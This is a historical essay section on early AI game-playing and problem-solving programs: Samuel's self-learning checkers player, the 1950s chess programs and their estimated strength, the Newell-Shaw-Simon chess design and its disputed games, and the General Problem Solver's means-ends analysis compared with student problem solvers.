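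When Samuel's program found that every line of play led to a win, it had no basis for choosing the quickest, so it could play on indefinitely without finishing the game. Samuel solved this by slightly reducing the magnitude of a score for each half-move between the current position and the result, which made the program choose quicker wins and slower losses. He also had it delete positions it hadn't used for some time, to save space.

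With about 53,000 positions stored, the program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had not improved much. Samuel described it as "a rather better-than-average novice, but definitely not as an expert". He estimated that a noticeably better middle game would need at least twenty times as many positions, or more than a million.

In the second method, which Samuel called learning by generalisation, the program changed how it evaluated positions. Its static evaluation was a formula like Shannon's, with a fixed term for the number of pieces and sixteen others for features of the position. The program selected these sixteen features from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied and set the weight of each.

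The program corrected the formula by comparing two scores. Suppose the formula gives a position a score of +2, but looking ahead from the next position gives +6. The formula was probably too pessimistic, so the features that had counted in the program's favour should get more weight and those that had counted against it should get less. The program recorded how often each feature had agreed with the direction of the correction and set the weights from this record. A feature that repeatedly ranked last went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top of the list replaced it.

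The program practised by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its formula during a game, while Beta kept the same one throughout. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula for the next game. If Alpha lost three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's formula, in case no small adjustment could improve it.

In the first test, Alpha started with sixteen arbitrarily chosen features, all with equal weights, and played 28 games against Beta.

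| Games | Won by Alpha | Lost by Alpha | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | Improving, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "Tricky but beatable", according to some fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | Approaching that of a better-than-average player |

Alpha had its worst results when it was playing best, because Beta received Alpha's improvements and became a better opponent. The wins and losses are therefore a poor measure of the program's strength, and the evidence that it improved comes mostly from the opinions in the last column. A series of games against the same few people, at the beginning and at the end, would have been more convincing.

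The learning was also erratic. At least twenty features held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed, so that the program now counted as a disadvantage what it had counted as an advantage. Samuel then made several changes, such as introducing new features a quarter as often, and ran a second series. In the first 28 games of that series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. He warned that the results of the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had prevented Beta from adopting Alpha's formula during some of the tests. The program now learned more steadily, and it usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead. But after those 28 games, it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a particular corner.

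Even with these weaknesses, Samuel's results were the best evidence from any game that programs could improve quickly. The same code went from playing badly to playing fairly well without anyone inventing a new heuristic. Samuel reported that the program became better at checkers than the person who wrote it after 8 or 10 hours of play. By contrast, the Los Alamos group had to correct MANIAC's bad habits by hand. In June 1958 Bernstein and his colleague Michael de V. Roberts could report only "some glimmerings of ideas" for a chess program that avoided repeating its mistakes (reprinted by History of Information).

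It was less clear how far the learning could go. The program could only choose from the features on Samuel's list and some combinations of them, and he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent others. He could not program some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use, because he couldn't define them. He also believed that his tests had "reached the stage of diminishing returns". This resembles the plateau the Logic Theorist had reached, though at a higher level and with less work by the programmer.

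Applying the method to chess would also have been slow. Samuel estimated that checkers has about 10^40 possible lines of play, while Shannon's estimate for chess was 10^120. At eight minutes a move, the speed of Bernstein's program, 28 practice games of forty moves a side would have taken nearly 300 hours on the 704.

### How far away the world champion was

Chess players now measure strength with Elo ratings. The United States Chess Federation adopted them in 1960, so any rating for a 1950s program is a retrospective guess. A "respectable beginner" might be rated about 1,000 today, a master at least 2,200, and a world champion of the late 1950s about 2,700.

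Each 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. With a gap of 1,700 points, the formula predicts that the program would score about one point in 18,000 games against the champion. If Bernstein's program deserved a rating of 1,400 rather than 1,000, it would score about one point in 1,800 games. The formula isn't reliable for such unequal opponents, but the exact numbers don't change the conclusion that these programs were at or near the bottom of the scale of human players, far below the championship level in the forecast.

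A faster computer alone would not have closed much of this gap. Stein and Ulam's program searched four half-moves ahead. From one position in a standard opening, they counted about 890 million possible sequences of six half-moves. They expected computers to perform nearly a million operations a second in two or three years, but thought that even those machines would take well over two hours to choose one move by examining every sequence. The computers they had were 50 to 100 times slower than that.

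They were more optimistic about tactics, and were confident that an improved program would find Frank Marshall's "golden move", a famous queen sacrifice from 1912, because a computer can work out a short forced sequence by trying every possibility. They thought the difficult part would be strategy, the slow preparation that makes such moves possible. They quoted the master Rudolf Spielmann, who said he could see the world champion Alexander Alekhine's combinations well enough, but not how Alekhine got the positions for them.

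People who wrote about the Los Alamos program disagreed about what would come next. Lasker thought that a newer IBM computer, due at MIT in 1957, could lead to "a tremendous improvement" in its play. The computer chess historian David Levy quotes a hopeful line from the group about a machine beating a strong player in the near future. But a strong player need not be a master, and in the original article, Stein and Ulam wrote that very likely no machine would play master chess "within the next 10 or perhaps even 20 years". They wrote this in January 1957, ten months before Simon's speech.

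## The Newell, Shaw and Simon chess program in 1958

When Newell, Shaw and Simon described their chess program in October 1958, it had not yet played a game. They had written code for only part of it and were still debugging that part. Eleven months earlier, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

The design was nevertheless more ambitious than those of its rivals. The program had to have a chess reason for every move it considered, and Newell, Shaw and Simon hoped this would let it search far fewer positions. Later writers claimed that it won a historic game, lost an embarrassing one and contributed to the invention of computer chess's most important search method. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

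### What existed at the time of the speech

Newell wrote his first design for a chess machine soon after hearing Selfridge's talk in September 1954. Bitsavers lists the RAND version of the paper under December 1954, about three months before the March 1955 date usually given. Simon later called it an imaginative design for playing chess "in humanoid fashion". Newell was more careful, warning that his mechanisms were so complicated that it was "impossible to predict whether they will work". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes this warning in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), an attack on the whole field that RAND itself issued.

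The group then put chess aside to work on logic. They reported in their October 1958 paper that they had only recently returned to chess and had written the code that spring.

| Date | The group's work on chess | Games its program had played |
|---|---|---|
| December 1954 to March 1955 | Newell's proposal, on paper | None |
| November 1957, the speech | The same proposal, and experience with heuristics from the Logic Theorist | None |
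| October 1958 | A new design, with code for two of its goals | None |

Simon may have had plans for the new program in mind when he gave the speech, but he can't have seen it choose a move on a computer, so any private evidence he had about chess was about the program's design.

### Goals

Newell, Shaw and Simon divided the game into separate concerns, which they called goals. These included king safety, the balance of material (which side has the more valuable pieces), control of the centre, development (getting pieces off their starting squares), attack on the enemy king and pawn promotion.

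Before each move, the program analysed the position and listed the relevant goals in order of importance. In the opening, for example, it put material balance first, followed by control of the centre and development. Promotion was another goal, but it hardly matters until later in the game.

Each goal came with three routines of its own.

| Routine | What it does | Example from material balance |
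|---|---|---|
| Move generator | Proposes moves that serve the goal | Move a threatened piece to safety |
| Static evaluation | Judges a position by that goal alone | Add up the values of the pieces |
| Analysis generator | Finds moves that could quickly change the judgement | Look for captures |

Bernstein's program also had routines that proposed moves for particular purposes, but it used the same ones to find its own moves and to work out what might follow. Newell, Shaw and Simon separated the two tasks. Their move generators proposed moves that had some merit, and the analysis checked those moves for flaws.

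The goals were also independent, so a programmer could add or remove one without rewriting the others. Paul Rushton and Tony Marsland, in a 1973 description reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *NSS*, say that the group made each goal a separate procedure for this reason. This independence was the design's main promise. If the program kept losing because it neglected its king, for example, someone could write a better king-safety goal without changing the rest.

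### Testing a move

Once a generator had proposed a move, the program made the move on an internal board and tried to evaluate the resulting position. It could evaluate only "dead" positions. Turing had used this word for positions with no exchange in progress. Newell, Shaw and Simon extended it to every goal, calling a position dead for a goal if no likely move would greatly change the judgement for that goal.

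If the position was not dead for some goal, that goal's analysis generator supplied the moves that might change the judgement. The program tried each move and repeated the test on the new position. It stopped following a line of play when the position was dead for every goal. It might try only a few such moves in a quiet position, but could try a great many when there were many possible captures.

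The program then evaluated the final position with a list of values, one for each goal, whereas Shannon's formula added everything into one number. It compared two positions on the most important goal first and went on to the next only if there was a tie. Suppose one line leaves White level in material with full control of the centre, and another leaves White a pawn ahead with no control of the centre. If material comes first on the list, the program ranks the second line higher without comparing control of the centre.

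The program compared moves by the highest-ranked goal first and went to the next goal only to break a tie, just as a dictionary orders words by the first letter and then by the second. The programmers therefore didn't have to guess how many tenths of a pawn a better centre was worth. In Shannon's formula, ten extra legal moves make up for a lost pawn, but in a dictionary ordering no goal ranked below material can make up for one. Good players often give up a pawn for a lasting advantage in position. The program could do this only if its analysis showed that it would win the pawn back or if a goal ranked above material favoured the sacrifice.

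Minimax works with these lists just as it does with numbers. Black chooses the reply that leads to the worst list for White, and that list becomes the value of White's move.

The program played the first move that reached a set standard. It went through the generators in order of importance, so it considered the most urgent moves first. If no move was good enough, it played the best one it had found. Simon had already argued in his economic work that people usually settle for a satisfactory option because they can't compare all the options. Newell, Shaw and Simon also considered a variant that would look for an acceptable move proposed by two different goals, since chess books praise moves that serve two purposes at once.

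### Two moves in an opening

A common opening shows how these parts fit together. Chess players label the columns a to h from White's left and the rows 1 to 8 from White's side. Suppose the program is White and has moved the pawn in front of its queen to d4, and Black replied by moving the opposite pawn to d5. To keep the example short, the program has only two goals, material balance and control of the centre, in that order.

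1. The centre-control generator proposes moving the king's pawn to e4, which would put two white pawns side by side in the middle of the board.
2. The position after this move is not dead for material, because Black's pawn on d5 can capture the pawn on e4.
3. After the capture, White has nothing to capture in return. The position is now dead for material, with White a pawn down, so the program rejects the move to e4.
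4. The centre-control generator then proposes moves that would prepare the pawn's advance. One of these brings the knight from b1 to c3, where it guards e4.
5. Black has no captures after the knight move, so material is level. The knight can recapture if Black takes a pawn on e4 next time, so White has also made progress in the centre. The move is acceptable, and the program plays it.

The knight move is sensible. Strong players more often advance the c2 pawn first, because the knight would block it, but a beginner who played like this would be doing well.

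Suppose Black brings a knight to f6, where it also attacks e4. If White moves the pawn to e4 at once, Black's knight takes it, White's knight recaptures, and Black's pawn takes White's knight. White is again a pawn down, so the program needs another guard for e4. The two moves that provide one immediately are the queen to d3 and the pawn from f2 to f3. With either, White can make the last capture on e4 and come out level.

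Most chess teachers would discourage both moves, because the queen on d3 is easy for Black's smaller pieces to chase and the pawn move weakens White's king. A program with only these two goals cannot take either drawback into account. Depending on which goals its programmers have written, it can play a few good opening moves and then a doubtful one, all for clear reasons.

### How much of the tree it left out

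After White's first move and Black's reply in this example, White has 27 legal moves. If Black has about as many replies to each, a full search two half-moves deep ends in over 700 positions. The selective search, with two goals, could find its knight move after looking at as few as three positions.

Newell and Simon's *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (1964) includes a search tree from one of the group's own programs, though not necessarily the 1958 version. Black considers only five possibilities at the start: three queen moves, a knight move and no move. Making no move is illegal in chess, but considering it is a good way to find out what the opponent is threatening. A person could read the whole tree, whereas most other chess programs examined too many positions for anyone to do so. The programs the paper discusses searched from about 50 to about 800,000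 positions.

They also admitted that heuristics of this kind limit the growth of the search tree but do not stop it. A complicated middle game may offer several captures, checks or threats at each step, and a search that follows them all can still become very large.

Like Bernstein's program, this one saved computation by considering only some of the possible moves, so it could overlook important ones. It could miss an immediate disaster if none of its goals had a generator for the relevant kind of move. Adding goals would fill some of these gaps, but each new goal would add moves to analyse and slow the program down.

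### Its part in the history of alpha-beta

Several histories associate the program with alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping parts of a minimax search that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose White has already found a move that keeps the game level. White then considers another move and finds that one of Black's replies wins a pawn. White can skip Black's other replies, because the move is already worse than the first one and examining more replies cannot make it better.

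That example uses only one limit. Full alpha-beta keeps two, the best result each player can already be sure of, and carries both down the tree. It can then stop searching a branch when a result deep inside it shows that a player would have chosen an alternative several moves earlier. In a search four half-moves deep, alpha-beta can cut the 810,000 final positions to about 1,800 if it always happens to look at the best move first.

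The one-sided version suited the NSS chess program, which only had to determine whether a move met its standard. A single bad reply was therefore enough to reject a move. In the opening above, Black's capture on e4 ruled out White's move, so White could ignore Black's other replies. The October 1958 paper seems to contain the first published account of pruning a game tree in this way, but its example is one-sided, so it is unclear whether the program also used the deeper cuts.

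The Chessprogramming wiki's page on the program describes its method as an "approximation" to alpha-beta, which fits this evidence well. The wiki's *Herbert Simon* page names Newell and Simon as inventors of alpha-beta, but says that John McCarthy, Samuel and others also invented it independently. The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes both the program and alpha-beta but doesn't state that the program used it.

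Alpha-beta pruning reduces the search without changing the answer that minimax would give. Considering only the moves that a program's goals suggest also reduces the search, but it can miss the best move. The NSS chess program probably kept its search small mainly through this riskier method.

### What the machine had done by October 1958

Newell, Shaw and Simon had coded only two of the design's goals, material balance and control of the centre. They had specified development but not yet coded it. The program was "not yet fully debugged", and they wrote that they could not say very much about its behaviour. In their comparison with the other chess programs, they listed its experience as no games and some hand simulation.

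Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that their program would need between one and ten hours for each move, so a game in which it made forty moves would take between 40 and 400 hours of computing. Bernstein's program searched a larger tree in minutes. The NSS program was slower despite its smaller tree because it did much more work on each position and was written in IPL, whose flexible lists took up a great deal of the JOHNNIAC's time.

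Newell, Shaw and Simon nevertheless described the program as good in the opening. Hand simulation can support a claim like this, as it did for Turing's program. Rushton and Marsland thought the simulations indicated that, at least in the opening, the program would choose moves for reasons similar to a chess player's. But the opening is where general advice about the centre and development works best. The simulations did not show whether the program could survive a middle game, where the Los Alamos program had lost its queen to a simple trap.

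Newell, Shaw and Simon made a stronger claim in a RAND paper of 16 September 1958, which Dreyfus quotes: "We have written a program that plays chess". In the same paper, they cited their "experience with the heuristics of logic and chess" when they predicted that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would provide the problem-solving power they needed. That experience included dozens of machine proofs in logic but no games of chess.

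According to Dreyfus, the description of the program as good in the opening soon led to larger claims about chess machines. In 1959 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies "up to some point in the middle game". At the same meeting, the philosopher Michael Scriven said machines were "already capable of a good game".

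Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied to Dreyfus at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He points out that Wiener's next sentence warned that the machines would "go very wrong and commit absurdities", and that Wiener was contrasting weak chess programs with strong checkers programs. The correction is fair, but even the milder version of the quotation credited chess programs with more than any had shown in a game. The NSS chess program's record can't have been the basis for Wiener's statement unless the program had started playing in the meantime.

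### The secretary

According to a popular story, which the Chessprogramming wiki quotes from the chess writer Bill Wall, NSS became the first chess program to beat a human player in 1958. Wall says the opponent was a secretary who had learned the game an hour before, and he concludes that the program had more skill than an adult could gain from an hour's teaching.

"Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity", published in October 1958, contradicts most of this. It reports no games, so the win would have to have come in the last weeks of the year. The scene is also hard to believe because the paper estimates the program's speed at one hour a move, so a game of only twenty moves would have kept the secretary waiting for twenty hours.

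Wall also says the program ran on an IBM 704. The same wiki page correctly says it ran on the JOHNNIAC, and the 704 was the computer Bernstein used. A win in 1958 would not have been the first either, because MANIAC had already beaten the Los Alamos laboratory assistant. The story about the secretary may well be a garbled account of that game, since the assistant was also a beginner, with Bernstein's computer and the wrong program added. This explanation is a guess, but there is no good reason to count the win as evidence about the NSS chess program.

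### The ten-year-old

Dreyfus gives a much less flattering account, writing that the program played five or six poor games and that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in its "last official bout" in October 1960.

Dreyfus gives no source for the game, although he gives page references for most of his quotations. But his paper was based on a talk he gave at RAND, which housed the JOHNNIAC and published the paper. He could easily have heard about the game there from someone who had seen it or kept the score. He also gives the exact month and number of moves, which suggests that he was working from some kind of record.

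Papert's reply makes the story more credible, because he was a well-informed and hostile reader who had no better account to offer. He was looking for mistakes and thought that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong", yet he accepted that a child had beaten the program in 1960, objecting that the program had not been "completely debugged". His reply is not independent confirmation, since he wasn't a member of the group and may simply have taken the result from Dreyfus.

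The defence about debugging is partly reasonable. If a coding mistake made the program throw away a piece, the loss is weak evidence against the design. But Papert doesn't identify any such mistake, and Newell, Shaw and Simon described the program as "not yet fully debugged" two years before the game. The defence also weakens any claim that the design was good, because a program with too many mistakes to be tested fairly can't support that claim.

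Dreyfus used the defeat to accuse Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping silent about their difficulties while others exaggerated their success. Papert answered that they had been frank, citing a RAND paper of February 1963 that described the level of chess programs as mediocre. The paper appeared more than two years after the game, so Dreyfus had some reason to complain about the delay. But he was wrong to imply that they had hidden the program's weakness, and he quotes the paper's verdict himself a few pages after making the charge.

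### The annotated game and the verdict of 1963

In 1963 the anthology *Computers and Thought* reprinted the October 1958 paper with an annotated game. The program hadn't played a game when the paper first came out, so this one must date from between October 1958 and 1963, at least eleven months after Simon's speech. Readers can easily mistake it for part of the original evidence.

An annotated game helps readers study how a program chooses its moves, because they can compare each move with the goals that might have produced it. But a single game is a poor measure of strength. The result depends heavily on the opponent, and readers can't tell whether a weakness came from the program's design, an unlucky position or a mistake in the code. Even Dreyfus's five or six games would be too few for a reliable rating, though a loss to a novice would make a high rating very unlikely.

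Dreyfus quotes the group as writing in February 1963 that the Los Alamos, Bernstein and NSS programs all played "roughly the same quality of chess (mediocre)" with roughly the same amount of computing time. If so, the NSS program was much faster than Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected in 1958, perhaps because they had improved the code or because their estimate was too pessimistic. At eight to twelve minutes a move, a 35-move game would take about five to seven hours, which makes the match with the ten-year-old easier to believe than at the speed they expected in 1958.

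The comparison is also the closest thing to a test of the group's main idea, that choosing moves by their purpose was the key to good chess. If that were right, the NSS chess program should have been clearly better than its rivals for the same amount of computing. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that it was only about as good. Few of its goals may have been finished, so better goals could still have made a difference, but the group had not shown this by playing games in 1958 or in the five years after.

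## The General Problem Solver and comparisons with human solvers

Newell, Shaw and Simon had to devise separate heuristics for their logic and chess programs. Neither the logic program's similarity test nor the chess program's routine for controlling the centre of the board was any help in the other subject. Even if both programs had worked well, they wouldn't have shown that a method could carry over to a third subject. Without such a method, each subject in Simon's forecasts, which covered chess, mathematics and music, would need its own research effort, with its own chance of failing.

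The General Problem Solver, or GPS, was the group's attempt to write the common part once. It was also meant to reproduce the way college students solve problems.

### Separating the method from the subject

Newell, Shaw and Simon described GPS at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the next month. GPS works on problems that can be stated in terms of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In logic, the objects are expressions and the operators are the rules of inference, while in chess they are positions and legal moves.

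The core of GPS referred only to objects, operators and differences in general. For each subject, people had to add a description of the objects, a list of operators, the differences to look for and a ranking of those differences. Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because it kept this information separate from the core and could use the same heuristics on different subjects. They did not claim that it could already solve every kind of problem, though the name suggests this.

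Chess was easier to describe in GPS's terms than to play by its method. GPS's main principle was to replace a goal with a set of easier goals, and its designers noted that no chess or checkers program so far, including their own, made essential use of it. They also thought GPS would need another type of goal for features such as control of the centre. A chess opponent adds a further difficulty, because he moves between the program's turns and will try to undo its progress.

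### Means-ends analysis

In means-ends analysis, the program finds a difference between the current state and the goal, then chooses an operator that reduces it. If the program can't apply the operator yet, it sets a subgoal of meeting the operator's conditions. Newell, Shaw and Simon's everyday example is a parent taking a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces. The car won't start without a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

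GPS had three main types of goal, which led to one another. To transform one object into another, it looked for a difference to reduce. To reduce a difference, it looked for an operator to apply. To apply an operator, it might first have to transform the object into a form that the operator accepted.

In its logic problems, unlike the Logic Theorist's, GPS had to turn a given expression into another using twelve rules. A table listed which rules could affect which differences between expressions. Some of its entries are shown below, with the most important differences first and ∧ meaning "and".

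| Difference | Example | Some rules that can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing letter | P, where the goal is P ∨ Q | A becomes A ∨ X, for any expression X |
| Sign | Q, where the goal is ¬Q | A → B becomes ¬B → ¬A |
| Connective | P → Q, where the goal is P ∨ Q | A ∨ B becomes ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B), or A → B becomes ¬A ∨ B |
| Grouping | P ∨ (Q ∨ R), where the goal is (P ∨ Q) ∨ R | A ∨ (B ∨ C) becomes (A ∨ B) ∨ C |
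| Position | Q ∨ P, where the goal is P ∨ Q | A ∨ B becomes B ∨ A, and A ∧ B becomes B ∧ A |

A difference in the whole expression ranked above any difference inside one of its parts.

In the paper's first example, GPS has to turn R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R.

1. R is on the left and should be on the right, which is a difference in position. The table suggests swapping the two sides, and this gives (¬P → Q) ∧ R.
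2. The part in brackets has an "implies" where the goal has an "or", which is a difference in connective. The first rule GPS tries is the one linking A ∨ B with ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B). This rule needs an "or" to work on, so GPS would first have to turn the "implies" into an "or". That is no easier than the problem it started with, so it rejects the subgoal.
3. The next rule turns A → B into ¬A ∨ B. Here A is ¬P, and two "not"s cancel, so the result is (P ∨ Q) ∧ R.
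4. P and Q are now the wrong way round. Swapping them gives (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, which is the goal.

GPS sets up 16 goals and subgoals along the way. The most interesting moment comes in the second step, when GPS rejects a subgoal because it is no easier than the goal it is meant to serve. GPS can apply this test in any subject, not only logic.

The problem is very easy. Newell, Shaw and Simon also regretted that, for lack of space, their examples concentrated on the correct path and gave a poor idea of how much trial and error was involved.

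### Trigonometry and planning

The paper's second subject was trigonometry, where the task was to show that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1. GPS used the same three types of goal and most of the same differences as in logic, with new operators such as tan x = sin x / cos x.

A student who had proved a few trigonometric identities would immediately change the tangent and cotangent into sines and cosines. In the paper's example, GPS first rewrites the tangent as 1 divided by the cotangent, then changes both cotangents into cosines over sines. It simplifies and multiplies out the brackets to reach sin² x + cos² x, which is 1, using 33 goals in all. Newell, Shaw and Simon admitted that GPS followed the student's rule only "in a cumbersome fashion" and thought it would have to learn such rules for each subject. If so, the general method would not cover much of the work of becoming good at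 a subject.

Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so Newell, Shaw and Simon added a planning method. GPS strips the details from a problem, solves the simpler version and uses that solution as a guide to the original. For example, if the task is to turn (R → ¬P) ∧ (¬R → Q) into ¬(¬Q ∧ P), ignoring the connectives, the "not"s and the order of the letters reduces it to getting from (PR)(QR) to (PQ). One plan is to take out PR and QR, then chain them through R.

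GPS then has to put the details back. It extracts R → ¬P and ¬R → Q, and turns the second into ¬Q → R so it can chain the two. The result is ¬Q → ¬P, which becomes Q ∨ ¬P and then ¬(¬Q ∧ P). GPS had first tried another plan, which worked in the simplified problem but failed in the real one.

Planning was a sensible response to the exponential growth that had limited the Logic Theorist. If there are ten choices at every step, a six-step solution is one of a million possible sequences. Splitting the problem into two three-step problems leaves only 2,000 sequences to search. Newell, Shaw and Simon called planning very powerful even after allowing for the time wasted on bad plans, but they gave no figures for how often a plan failed or how much time planning saved.

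### What had run by the end of 1958

Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, dates the program's first development to 1957. That agrees with Simon's recollection that the idea of means-ends analysis came that summer. The first version was written for the JOHNNIAC in a later form of IPL, but Newell gives no date for its first run.

The report of 30 December 1958 is 30 pages long, and Bitsavers lists a revised RAND version from February 1959. SSRC's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* describes a training institute held from 30 June to 18 July 1958, between the speech and the report, where participants studied existing programs. Its examples are programs for proving theorems in logic, selecting a chess move, simulating people's choices between two alternatives, and simple discrimination and memorising. GPS isn't among them, which is a small clue to its status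 that summer, although the list may not be complete.

GPS was therefore in early development at the time of the speech and had a written report by the end of 1958, but there is no dated run on any task from either period. It may have produced some results on the JOHNNIAC during 1958, since the group was working on it then. But even the Paris paper doesn't give running times, the number of problems attempted or a success rate. Its lists of goals are good evidence of how the method works, but they would look the same whether a computer or a person had followed the rules, so they are poor evidence of what the machine did.

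Newell's 1963 guide prints a computer's record of the problem R ∧ (¬P → Q). By then GPS had outgrown the JOHNNIAC's 4,096 words of fast memory and moved to IBM computers with about eight times as much. In the version he describes, the only complete subjects were logic and a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Trigonometry, the subject of the example in Paris four years earlier, was not among them.

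### Students thinking aloud

The Logic Theorist's heuristics came largely from its designers' ideas about how they themselves solved problems. For GPS, the group asked college sophomores to solve logic problems while saying as much as they could about what they were thinking.

Newell and colleagues treated what a person says while working as behaviour, like circling an answer in a test, and not as an explanation of how the person's mind works. A computer can print its goals and the rules it tries, so an experimenter can compare the printout with a record of what the person said. Suppose a student says that the "implies" has to go, tries a rule and gives up on it. The experimenter can check whether the program sets the same goal, tries the same rule and gives up at the same point. This is a much stricter test than checking whether both reach the same answer.

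When the group submitted its psychology paper in July 1957, four months before the speech, it had not compared the Logic Theorist in detail with human solvers. O. K. Moore and Scarvia Anderson had already studied people solving logic problems, but their problems differed too much from the program's to allow such a comparison. Newell and colleagues were repeating and extending those experiments with Peter Houts and changing their program to predict what people would do. According to Simon, means-ends analysis came from the record of a single person.

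Two years later, the Paris paper still didn't give the number of students or the number of their steps that GPS had reproduced. It referred readers to a RAND paper, Newell and Simon's *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959), for GPS's success as a psychological theory. It dated that paper August 1958, but the Stanford copy is dated 28 January 1959. Another RAND paper, *GPS, A Program That Simulates Human Thought*, did not follow until April 1961, according to Bitsavers.

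Newell, Shaw and Simon built GPS to describe the students' behaviour as closely as possible, and they could keep adjusting the program until it fitted the records they had used to build it. A good match with those records would therefore prove little. To test the program, they needed to predict the steps of new students, or of the same students on new problems.

Some differences between programs and people were clear without an experiment. In 1970, Simon and Newell wrote in *Human Problem Solving* that a person's short-term memory holds about seven symbols and that storing one permanently takes 5 to 10 seconds. The Logic Theorist kept a growing list of subproblems without losing track of which ones it had already failed to solve. Simon and Newell say it typically searched a tree of about 50 branches for its harder proofs, which few students could keep track of without paper. They acknowledge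 "important differences" between its processes and human ones.

### Hints, preparation and insight

In their 1958 paper, Newell and colleagues argued that the Logic Theorist's behaviour resembled human problem solving in several general ways, but they did not claim a step-by-step match. Their data came from running the program. They changed what it had in memory before it started, as a psychologist might change what a student had studied.

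| Theorem to prove | In memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.12 | All the earlier theorems | Proved in about 10 seconds, in one step |
| 2.12 | The axioms only | Not proved |
| 2.12 | The axioms and theorem 2.03 | Proved in 15 minutes, in three steps |
| 2.48 | All the earlier theorems | Proved in about 45 minutes |
| 2.48 | The axioms and theorem 2.16 | Proved in about 15 minutes |

Newell, Shaw and Simon compared theorem 2.03 to a hint. Theorem 2.12 is p → ¬¬p, and 2.03 is (p → ¬q) → (q → ¬p). Substituting ¬p for p and p for q in 2.03 reduces the problem to proving ¬p → ¬p, which takes one use of chaining and one of substitution. The Logic Theorist couldn't prove 2.12 without 2.03, and a student might well need the same hint.

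But nearly any program that builds on stored theorems would do better with a useful one in memory, so the effect of the hint doesn't show that the Logic Theorist searched in a human way. Newell and colleagues wrote that such results "are easily reproduced in the laboratory with humans". They explained how to set up the experiment but reported no results.

The Logic Theorist took about three times as long to prove theorem 2.48 when it had the longer list of theorems, although the proof then needed two steps instead of three. Newell and colleagues compared this to "set", the psychologists' term for a readiness to respond in a particular way. In experiments by Abraham Luchins, for example, people who had solved several puzzles by one method kept using it when a much easier one was available. The comparison is loose, because the program was slow from having too many options, while Luchins's subjects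 had stopped looking for others.

Newell, Shaw and Simon found a better example of set in the order in which the Logic Theorist tried its methods. While searching for a theorem to use in substitution, the program did not pick out theorems that would be useful later for detachment. They also counted its initial description of the axioms as preparation. Both effects came from efforts to make the program efficient, not to imitate people. That makes them a little more persuasive, although a program could easily prepare in advance for reasons unrelated to psychology.

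The paper's account of insight is its most useful part, and it hardly depends on data. Psychologists had argued over whether people solve problems by trial and error or by suddenly grasping the structure. The Logic Theorist did some of both. It tried one theorem after another, but its matching routine used the structure of the goal to choose substitutions. How much trial and error an observer saw depended on how much the computer printed. If it printed only the finished proof, the solution would seem sudden, as other people's solutions often do.

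The paper also says that the program learned, mainly by storing each theorem it proved and using it in later proofs. But the experimenters also let it use theorems it had failed to prove, so they supplied some of what it appeared to learn.

Newell and colleagues pointed out that a program predicts which problems a person will solve and how long each will take relative to the others. They could have tested the Logic Theorist's predictions by teaching some students the rules, giving them the same 52 theorems in the same order, and comparing the students' successes and times with the program's. The paper contains no such comparison. Simon and Newell later said the claim that the Logic Theorist explained the process of human thought, and not merely the result, "rested on slender evidence".

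### From a student's methods to an expert's

Newell and colleagues listed the program's ability to find proofs as the first and most important evidence that it worked like a person. They argued that the only other fully specified methods were exhaustive searches, which were hopelessly slow. Wang's program removed that argument in the summer of 1958. It found proofs with an algorithm no student would use, so finding proofs couldn't be evidence that a program used human methods.

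The group nevertheless had a reason to think the psychology supported the forecasts. They had built the Logic Theorist in the "firm belief" that a practicable program would need many of the processes people use. They also expected the mental program a person uses to solve mathematical problems to resemble the one for choosing a chess move. If both beliefs were right, studying students doing logic would also help with chess, and every improvement in the psychology would make the machines more capable.

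Comparison with human players gives some support to the view that championship chess needed better heuristics much more than a faster computer. A chess champion manages with a short-term memory of a few symbols and, by Simon and Newell's later estimate, elementary mental processes that take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. The Logic Theorist's primitives took about 30 milliseconds, so it was already working at something like human speed.

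The evidence was limited because it came from beginners. A program that reproduced every step of a sophomore's work on an easy logic problem would be only as good at logic as a sophomore. Its general method might be the same as an expert's, but the records wouldn't contain the expert's specific knowledge, and a chess champion presumably knows a great deal about the game that a beginner doesn't. It was also unclear whether the programs could use that much knowledge, since a few dozen extra theorems had slowed the Logic Theorist down.

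The two aims could also conflict. Simon and Newell's strategy for simulating thought ruled out anything people couldn't do, such as very rapid arithmetic. That rule is reasonable for a psychologist, but someone trying to build a chess champion would be giving up the computer's main advantage over its opponent. According to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell turned increasingly to the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept the group's first three programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

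## Did the results support a ten-year forecast?

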